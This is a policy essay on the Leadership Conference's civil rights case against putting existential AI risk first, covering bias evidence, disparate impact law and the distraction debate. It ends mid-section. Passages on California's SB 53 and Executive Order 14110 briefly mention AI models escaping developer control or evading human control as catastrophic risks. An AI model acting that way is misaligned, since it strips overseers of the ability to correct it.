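# The Leadership Conference's civil rights case against putting existential risk first in AI policy

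## What did the Leadership Conference say about existential risk, and whom was it answering?

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of American advocacy organisations that campaigns against discrimination in voting, housing, employment, policing and other parts of public life. In July 2023 it told the White House that a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) should have civil rights at its centre. It wrote in the same submission that discrimination by AI systems was concrete and already happening, whereas the "existential" threats that worried others (human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over AI) were speculative. This comparison fills a few sentences of a long document, and the coalition has barely returned to it. It is still the coalition's clearest public statement on which harms should come first, a question that divides people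 who want governments to regulate AI.

### The coalition and its Center

According to the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), the coalition now has more than 240 national organisations, against the "more than 230" it counted in 2023. Maya Wiley, a civil rights lawyer, is its president and chief executive. Much of its standing in Washington rests on an older record. Adkins and Mills, in *AI, Civil Rights, and the Future of Our Democracy*, report a tribute from Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, who credited the coalition with a key role in the passage of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the law that created Burrows's agency. (Adkins and Mills were legal interns at the coalition, so this is a house account, though the history is not in dispute.)

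The coalition was working on automated decisions long before chatbots. The Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) announced the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data, which the coalition issued that February with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and others. The groups wanted an end to high-tech profiling, closer scrutiny of computerised decisions about jobs, health, education and credit, and protection for people harmed by inaccurate data. Wade Henderson, then the coalition's president, warned of "dragnet surveillance" and "discriminatory decisions". Most of what the coalition now asks for on AI comes from that list. It calls the central problem algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system, without justification, treats a protected group worse or produces worse outcomes for it.

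The Leadership Conference Education Fund, the coalition's research and education arm, launched the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (the Center) on 7 September 2023, two months after the submission to the White House. The coalition and the Fund run the Center jointly. The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* page lists three areas of work: AI and privacy, industry accountability, and broadband access. In the launch announcement, *Leadership Conference Education Fund Announces Its "Center for Civil Rights and Technology"* (2023), Wiley named disinformation, deepfakes and discrimination as the harms that "bad actors" could do with AI. The announcement did not mention extinction. It also said that Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, would advise Wiley on AI.

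### The extinction statement and the replies to it

By then, two ways of ranking the dangers of AI had publicly come into conflict. Under the existential-risk framing, AI policy should give priority to preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, while under the civil rights framing it should begin with documented harms to people's rights, such as discrimination, surveillance and exclusion. Someone who believes in both kinds of harm still has to choose between the framings, because they disagree about which should come first.

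On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the organisers' reason for keeping the statement short, which was that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and a short text might open up discussion.

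In their press release, the organisers also called it "crucial" to address the damage AI was already doing, and their director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. But few people read press releases to the end, and the sentence that was reported around the world didn't mention present harms such as wrongly rejected mortgage applications.

A reply of sorts came in mid-June from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting for research on bias and accountability in computing. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that the statement came a few weeks after the one on extinction and had more than 150 signatories, including Nelson. The list later passed 250. The signatories pointed to biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and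 language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They wrote that years of research had anticipated such harms and shown how to design, audit or resist the systems responsible, and that policymakers should use the tools that exist.

The text is milder than a rebuttal of the extinction statement, though its timing makes it easy to read as one. Its signatories never mention extinction, and they open by welcoming the "growing calls" for AI that protects the public interest. They include Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, known for studying bias in AI, but also Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who is unlikely to have signed a dismissal of his own field. Others in the same circles explicitly refused to choose between present harms and future risks. The Institute for Advanced Study, where Nelson is a professor, hosts an AI Policy and Governance Working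 Group whose members have quite different outlooks. In 2023 they agreed that present harms and "neglected risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention.

The journal *Nature* made a sharp version of the argument in an editorial on 27 June 2023, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote its conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editors called instead for serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them. Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, who had both led the Cambridge centre at some point, replied within the month. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before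 anyone can safely ignore it, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule out existential risk from AI. Belfield, who had recently signed the FAccT statement, commented on their draft.

### The comments of 7 July 2023

The coalition was formally answering the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which wanted the public's views on a National AI Strategy it was drafting. OSTP (2023) published its request, with a deadline of 7 July, on 26 May, four days before the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. In a footnote to a submission two years later, *Leadership Conference Comments to National Science Foundation on National AI R&D Strategy*, the coalition dates its response to the day of the deadline. The response never names the Center and mentions only a "longer-term concern that some have raised".

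Nine other organisations signed the text alongside the Leadership Conference. They were Access Now, the American Association of People with Disabilities, the ACLU, the Anti-Defamation League, the think tank Center for American Progress, the Communications Workers of America, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Consumer Law Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The coalition's other members did not sign individually, so the text is good evidence of the coalition's position but weaker evidence of what each of its 230-odd members thought.

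Nearly all of the submission concerns housing, credit, hiring, emotion recognition, public benefits and jobs. The passage on existential threats comes early, in a paragraph that begins by granting that other matters "merit attention", namely national security, the ability to compete globally and competition in the marketplace. The Leadership Conference then makes four claims in quick succession, and they need separating because each would need different evidence:

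- Discrimination is a "concrete, imminent harm" that already affects people, while the harm from existential threats is "speculative".
- Policymakers can take concrete action against discrimination now.
- By doing so they will "help prevent tomorrow's crisis".
- The country will not get what it wants in security and competitiveness either, unless AI systems are trustworthy, meaning "safe, effective, and equitable".

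"Speculative" describes the state of the evidence. People have lost homes and jobs to faulty algorithms, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. The word doesn't specify a probability or settle how a government should weigh a small or unknown chance of an enormous loss against a certain but smaller one. Price and Connelly pressed this point against *Nature* two weeks later. The coalition also wrote "relative to", which makes the claim a comparison. It ranks discrimination first because that harm is better established, and a reader could accept the ranking and still take existential risk seriously.

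The coalition uses the word "existential" twice in the paragraph, first plainly and then, in the next sentence, in quotation marks. The quotation marks may be meant to show some distance from the label, but they are weak evidence of that.

The coalition never says which crisis it means in its promise about "tomorrow's crisis". It may mean discrimination on a larger scale, since it warns later in the submission that the harms of AI will become more frequent and more severe as companies roll out new systems. On that reading the claim is modest and close to common sense, because it is about fixing a biased system before it spreads. The coalition may instead mean the existential crisis it mentions in the sentences just before the promise. The submission's next paragraph supports this second reading, because it cites experts for the idea that dealing with current harms will "lay a strong foundation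 for regulating future risks". The claim is then much stronger, since rules against biased lending would somehow have to make it easier to control much more powerful systems. Quite possibly the coalition did not distinguish the two.

The coalition presents civil rights as a condition for achieving security and competitiveness, which are other people's priorities. The next sentence opens with "Likewise", which suggests that the same holds for existential risk, and that a government that cannot make current systems fair and reliable will not make future ones safe, though the coalition does not say this explicitly.

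The coalition does not deny that AI could threaten humanity's survival, ask the government to stop funding or discussing work on such threats, or accuse anyone of fearmongering. It also does not argue that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction argument. *Nature*'s editors came very close to making that argument, but the coalition cited them for a milder claim.

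The passage is weakest in its use of sources. It introduces the comparison between concrete and speculative harm with "as global leaders have pointed out", but the only note in the paragraph cites the *Nature* editorial, and a scientific journal, though influential, is not a global leader in any ordinary sense. Four months later, the vice president of the United States gave a speech that would have fitted the phrase.

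The FAccT statement supports the coalition's argument only a little better. The coalition quotes it accurately and at length, but the line about a strong foundation for regulating future risks is the coalition's own interpretation. The FAccT signatories wrote that their research covered AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and that tools for "a safer technological future" were already available. That supports the claim that policymakers can act now, but the signatories did not say whether acting now would reduce some later and larger danger.

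### Whose threat counts as existential?

On 1 November 2023, the day before joining Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, which the White House published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Harris begins with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons that could kill millions, the kind of threat people usually mean by "existential". Strictly, these are catastrophic risks, meaning very large harms that humanity might well survive, but Harris presents them as threats to "the very existence of humanity" and calls them profound "without question". She then describes an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asks, "is that not existential for him?" She asks the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, the family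 of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and democracies flooded with disinformation.

The coalition had accepted that "existential" referred to extinction and called the fear of it speculative. Harris accepted that fear but broadened the word, so that a threat could be existential for one person, a family or a form of government. Her definition of AI safety therefore covered "the full spectrum of AI risk", from humanity as a whole down to individuals and communities. This was effective rhetoric, but it made "existential" less useful for policy, because losing a health plan and human extinction require different institutions and different evidence, whichever is more urgent.

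Wiley approved of Harris's speech. Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Raises Civil Rights Concerns to Biden-Harris Administration over Harmful A.I* (2023) relays her comments to *The New York Times*, in which she called the speech a "counterweight" and said that Harris had "real people who are the wind in her sails on this". According to Skadden, it was a counterweight to big technology interests and others who played down the risks. These second-hand remarks are the closest thing on record to another direct statement by Wiley on existential risk. Neither Wiley nor the Center's staff seem to have repeated the 2023 comparison in their own words.

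The Leadership Conference spoke about present harms. Days after the submission to OSTP, Wiley took part in a roundtable with Harris and afterwards warned that AI could widen gaps of race, income and gender, according to Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Urges Vice President Harris to Protect against Discriminatory AI* (2023). At the Center's first big event, in February 2024, Wiley told the audience that "frontier systems, AI, is built on bias", according to Adkins and Mills. In debates about extinction, people worry about the power of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, but Wiley was worried about what had gone into them. In the Leadership Conference's *Building an AI Future That Is Safe for All of Us*, published that spring, the Center urged policymakers to address "the real harms people are experiencing right now". It was answering technologists and lawmakers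 who put innovation ahead of equity, and the piece does not mention people who fear extinction.

Some of the coalition's partners used the word "existential" more readily. In May 2024 the coalition and four other groups wrote to Senators Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds, who were about to publish a plan for AI legislation. (Wiley's response to the plan, in the Leadership Conference's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship* (2024), is dated 15 May.) In the release about the letter, Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers' Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*, Lisa Gilbert, the consumer group's executive vice president, called unchecked AI "an existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy". She was describing a threat to livelihoods and institutions rather than to human survival. In the same release, Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi, then head of the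 Center, asked Congress for basic protections so that "technology benefits all", but did not use the word "existential".

The coalition has remained reticent. In its July 2026 letter to the House Democratic commission on AI, the Leadership Conference asked for bias testing, privacy rules and stronger liability, and mentioned neither existential nor catastrophic risk. The ACLU of New Jersey, a state affiliate of one of the ten signatories of 2023, has been blunter. Its *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (September 2026) complains of companies that advertise "even the world-ending potential of their own products", and warns that amid such talk "we risk losing sight" of the inequality that AI is already making worse. This is the distraction argument, which the coalition itself could have made in 2023 but did not.

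## What would each approach regulate?

The coalition sent its comments to a White House office in July 2023. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, answered the same request very differently in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues accepted that foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other companies build products) were already doing significant harm. But they thought more extreme risks might follow as the models grew more capable, and they asked for regulation specifically for frontier models.

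The two submissions differ over what should trigger a legal duty. In civil rights law, the trigger is a decision about a person, such as who gets a job, loan, home or benefit, or whom the police arrest. The tool used to make the decision can be very simple. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court case from which much of this law descends, the tools were a high-school diploma requirement and two written tests. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question about any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires. In frontier-safety rules, the trigger is a property of the model or its developer, such as the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities or the developer's revenue, so the duty can arise before anyone has used the model.

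Each trigger misses most of what the other covers. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a perfect 16-year record of paying rent, was turned down for a flat because of a score from a company called SafeRent. In *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for the Center, Bains (2026), a civil rights lawyer who had worked in the Biden White House, explains that the scoring system did not properly count Louis's housing voucher, though vouchers cover about 73 per cent of the rent on average. SafeRent settled the case for almost $2.3 million. No threshold for computing power would have covered that software. Anti-discrimination law, in turn, does not apply to a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because such a model does not decide who gets a flat.

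### Both triggers in one executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used both approaches. Its best-known clause required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) and to share their safety test results. Few if any models had reached 10²⁶ at the time, so the rule mainly concerned models of the near future. In the order's civil rights sections, which had no such threshold, Biden told agencies to address discrimination in hiring, tenant screening, public benefits and criminal justice. The housing department published guidance on tenant screening the following April.

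President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Agencies also removed civil rights guidance from their websites early in his administration, according to Bains. The revocation weakened the frontier strand more, because people who had lost a job or a flat through an algorithm's decision could still sue under the civil rights statutes of the 1960s, but no older AI safety law supported the reporting rule.

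States then passed their own frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, again applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Neither law counts discrimination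 as a catastrophic risk, even if a frontier model rejected every Black job applicant in the country.

A compute threshold lets a company work out in advance whether it is covered, and it can apply before anyone is harmed. But it is a crude measure of danger, since newer models do more with the same computing power. Schuett and colleagues conceded that the scope of frontier regulation was hard to define.

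### Rules for the government's own AI

Executive Order 14110 also called for rules on federal agencies' own use of AI, which gave the coalition something close to what it had requested. In June 2023, the Leadership Conference and more than 60 other groups had sent the White House a letter titled *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*. The letter urged the administration to make the AI Bill of Rights, a voluntary list of principles from 2022, binding on agencies.

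The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) did much of this in its March 2024 memo M-24-10. A use of AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, as with software that controls a dam. Neither category depended on how powerful the model was. Agencies had to test both kinds of system in realistic conditions and monitor them, or stop using them. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to check for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions and offer human review.

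The coalition had praised the draft but wanted to close its loopholes. Its *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023) objected that an agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirements too easily, and asked for waivers to expire and for agencies to publish them. The coalition also wanted the public to be able to nominate uses for the rights-impacting list. It pointed out that state and local agencies make most decisions on public benefits, and that the draft's provisions on notice and remedy fell short of what the Constitution already requires for those decisions.

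In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. Whether a system is covered still depends on the decisions it is used for, and agencies must still test covered systems, assess their effects and give people a way to appeal. The coalition had wanted this decision-based trigger in order to protect civil rights, but OMB dropped the explicit duty to look for discrimination.

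### How good is the evidence of discrimination?

The coalition calls discrimination by AI a concrete harm, and many studies and lawsuits support that claim. But advocates misinterpret two of the most quotable numbers.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law writes on its *AI Civil Rights Act* page that mortgage algorithms denied Black applicants "up to 80% more often" than similar white applicants. Senator Ed Markey has used the same figure, the San Antonio Observer reported. It matches the result of an investigation by The Markup, a non-profit newsroom. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) explains the method. The journalists analyzed 2,433,071 applications for conventional home loans from 2019, using a logistic regression with 17 variables, including income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. With the other variables held constant,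 Black applicants were "1.8 times as likely" as white applicants to be denied.

That 1.8 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in probability. If lenders rejected 10 per cent of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high would mean rejecting about 17 per cent of comparable Black applicants, or 67 per cent more. "Up to" is also wrong, since 1.8 is the national estimate and the figure for Chicago was 2.5. More importantly, the study can't show that "mortgage algorithms" caused the difference. Software does much of the underwriting, but the data record lenders' decisions, and the study did not separate the software's effect from that of loan officers.

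The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit history, according to National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back*. The government collects the scores but does not release them. Martinez replied with a survey in which almost 60 per cent of bankers worried most about high debt-to-income ratios and only 10 per cent about low credit scores. But credit scores can still explain part of the gap even if they matter less, because Black applicants have lower scores on average. The gap between equally creditworthy applicants is probably smaller than 1.8, though nobody outside government and the industry can say by how much. Under disparate impact law, however, a lender may also have to justify using credit scores.

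Algorithms may also discriminate less than people do. *Comments opposing HUD NPRM algorithmic defenses*, a submission against a proposed federal housing rule, cites research by Bartlett and colleagues, who found that online lenders' algorithms discriminated 40 per cent less than face-to-face lenders. The online lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers 5.3 basis points (0.053 percentage points) more on purchase loans.

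The hospital figure has a worse problem. The Leadership Conference and three other groups wrote in *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024) that a widely used algorithm had led to "28.8% of Black patients being incorrectly deemed ineligible for additional care". The research behind this is *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm predicted future spending as a substitute for need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, they were sicker than white patients with the same score. Near the cut-off for automatic enrolment in a care programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients.

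Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated enrolment by health, which raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That difference of 28.8 percentage points describes the make-up of the selected group, not the proportion of Black patients whom the algorithm wrongly excluded, which would be nearer 7 per cent on a rough calculation, since only the top 3 per cent of scores led to automatic enrolment. The bias was still large. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's maker to change what it predicted, and this removed 84 per cent of the bias, which is good support for the coalition's claim that policymakers can act on such harms now.

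The best-known evidence on hiring is a lawsuit that has not reached a verdict. Bains reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection arrived within an hour. In July 2024 a federal judge threw out the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, and in May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim.

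Experiments offer evidence of bias that the lawsuit can't yet provide. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put different names on otherwise identical résumés and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used about 361,000 résumés and found a more mixed pattern. Chatbots scored women higher and Black men lower, by margins that would shift the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Both teams tested models that developers have since replaced, and neither observed a real employer's hiring. Both found a disadvantage for Black men, but its size is unknown.

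Bains cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) as evidence about facial recognition in surveillance, but it tested software that classifies faces as male or female. It found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The government study that Bains also cites is more relevant to policing. It covered 189 facial recognition algorithms and found more false matches for Black and East Asian faces, and a false match can lead police to jail the wrong person. Emotion recognition has a more basic defect. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, reviewed the research and concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to what someone feels. Equal error rates across groups would not fix this, which is why the coalition keeps asking whether a system works at all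 as well as whether it is fair.

A different problem for people with disabilities is that developers often design systems without considering them. Proctoring software flags some disabled students' unusual eye and body movements as cheating, according to The Leadership Conference. In 2024, the ACLU complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that personality tests from the consulting company Aon include questions about traits close to the symptoms of autism. In its comments on the draft OMB memo, The Leadership Conference also asked agencies to build systems that meet accessibility standards and to take account of people's languages.

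### A worked example of disparate impact

All of these cases raise the question of what a victim has to prove. Under disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. This doctrine suits software well because few developers set out to discriminate and outsiders can rarely inspect the code.

Suppose an employer's screening program passes 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants. The pass rates are 50 and 30 per cent, a ratio of 0.6. Under the four-fifths guideline, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program would have had to pass 400 Black applicants to reach 0.8.

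The guideline is a rule of thumb, and courts usually also look for a gap that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Here the gap is about nine standard errors wide, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If only five of ten white applicants and three of ten Black applicants had passed, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. A ratio can also satisfy the guideline when the gap is probably not due to chance, as it would at 0.9 if 450 of the 1,000 Black applicants had passed.

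A ratio of 0.6 doesn't make the program illegal. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, the argument goes like this:

- The applicants must show that a particular practice causes the gap. If they cannot separate the parts of a decision process, the statute lets them treat it as one practice.
- The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", for instance with data showing that people who scored well went on to do the job better.
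- If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap that the employer refuses to adopt. They might show that a version that ignored career breaks would predict performance just as well and pass 420 Black applicants.

With AI, that last step becomes more promising, because developers can often build several equally accurate models with different effects on different groups. But much depends on what counts as equally accurate. Bains describes a dispute at Upstart, an online lender, where an independent monitor found changes to the lending model that would narrow the racial gap in approvals. Upstart refused to make them because they would make the model less accurate. The monitor thought the loss was too small to matter in practice and believed a court would agree.

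### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". That December the Justice Department removed it from the rules for recipients of federal money without asking for public comment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked for comment before removing it from federal credit rules and received roughly 64,500 responses, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The change took effect in July 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) decided to stop investigating on the basis of disparate impact, and its only Democratic appointee objected that AI hiring tools can carry "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

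*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on 9 June, makes the fullest legal argument. It keeps the three-step test but changes what each side must show. An employer need only show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and hiring criteria count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Applicants must meet a strict standard of causation from the start and produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. Under this version of the test, the employer in the example would almost always win.

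The lawyers argue that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race. They point to New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did best on it. Bains answers that the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city had not properly checked whether its exam was job-related or had a better alternative, and that disparate impact doctrine has never required equal results. Bains has the better reading of the precedents, and in 2015 the Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing. But the worry about incentives is fair. An employer that sees 0.6 on a dashboard can pay for a proper study of its program or, for less money, quietly adjust the program until the number reaches 0.8.

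The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and applicants can still sue. The four-fifths guideline is more at risk. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January, and had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that employers would still face liability but lose the official method for defending themselves. New York and New Jersey, by contrast, have written the disparate impact doctrine into their own law, according to Gurrieri's *Feds, States' Disparate Impact Split Adds Compliance Wrinkle* (2026).

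### What the coalition wants instead

In its July 2026 letter to House Democrats, the Leadership Conference asked Congress to write disparate impact liability into AI law for both developers and deployers (the companies that use a system on people). It compared AI with other unsafe products, whose makers cannot avoid liability by saying they meant no harm. It also asked for mandatory bias testing, independent audits, enforcement by the FTC and state attorneys general, and a right for individuals to sue.

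These remedies make most sense as answers to practical obstacles in the worked example. Rejected applicants may not know that software screened them, so they need notice. The company holds the figures of 500 and 300, so someone independent has to test for the gap. An appeal to a human is faster than a lawsuit, and the right to sue matters most when federal agencies stop bringing cases, as they now have. In its 2024 comments, the Leadership Conference added that audits should begin before launch and continue afterwards, and that a company should withdraw a system if it cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

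The AI Civil Rights Act, which Markey first introduced in 2024 and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law champions, would turn most of this list into federal law. It would forbid algorithms that discriminate in important decisions about people, including through disparate impact. It would also require independent evaluation of algorithms before and after a company deploys them, and allow individuals to sue. Congress has not passed it.

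### An answer about auditing to a question about misuse

In early 2024 the coalition had to comment directly on frontier models. Executive Order 14110 had told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study powerful models with open weights, which let anyone download the numerical parameters that determine how the models behave. Developers cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. The order's definition of these models mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control.

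The Leadership Conference, the ACLU, the Center for American Progress and the National Fair Housing Alliance acknowledged the "significant discourse" about risks but urged the NTIA to recognise the benefits of openness. They argued that outside researchers and journalists could examine an open model for bias, and that open models might reduce a few large companies' control of the market. The risks they discussed were discriminatory hiring, rejected housing vouchers and leaks of personal data. They did not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks of weapons or cyberattacks. They still wanted open models to be regulated, and said that openness alone would not solve the problem of oversight.

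Their examples don't quite fit the question either. One was PATTERN, which the federal prison system uses to predict reoffending, and another was a Pennsylvania county's tool for choosing which families to investigate for child neglect. Both are scoring systems far smaller than a frontier model, and reviewers learned about them from the training data and design as well as the weights. An auditor can also get that access under contract or by law, without the company publishing anything. The NTIA had to consider the danger of giving it to everyone. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict them for now.

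## Do the reasons for putting present harms first hold up?

In 2023 the coalition gave two reasons that bear directly on its ranking: that discrimination was an established harm while existential threats were speculative, and that acting on discrimination would help prevent "tomorrow's crisis". Some of its allies also made the distraction argument, but the coalition never did. That argument is the easiest of the three to test because it is a simple claim about cause and effect.

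### The distraction argument

Critics mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, and they rarely spelled out how the distraction was supposed to happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did it for them. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but the reconstruction is a fair one.) Talk of existential risk, on this version, has four effects:

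- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate debates on AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future systems.

The other premise is that these effects, if they are real, distract from the harm AI is doing now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find little support. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear more simply. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. And in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. (That example has aged, since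 he signed SB 53 a year later.)

This is a rather demanding standard for the critics, who need only one of the four effects to be real. Swoboda and colleagues concede there could be "some" distraction. For instance, a developer who spends a safety budget on removing bias from training data may be doing nothing about existential risk, and vice versa.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms, another about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style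 of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

The doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller increase could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests. But in the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference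 well within chance. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias, at least after reading about it once. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treats the whole distraction claim as refuted. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants rated each risk separately and could rate them all high, but a Senate office with one technology adviser can't give every risk full attention. A review of research, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction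 in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Campaigners against extinction may have a harder job with the public than those who focus on present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Drawing on message tests with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

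### Who had the ear of Congress?

The critics had more evidence in Washington. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna are the main funders of this foundation, which has long worried that AI could threaten human survival. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows, who worked through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

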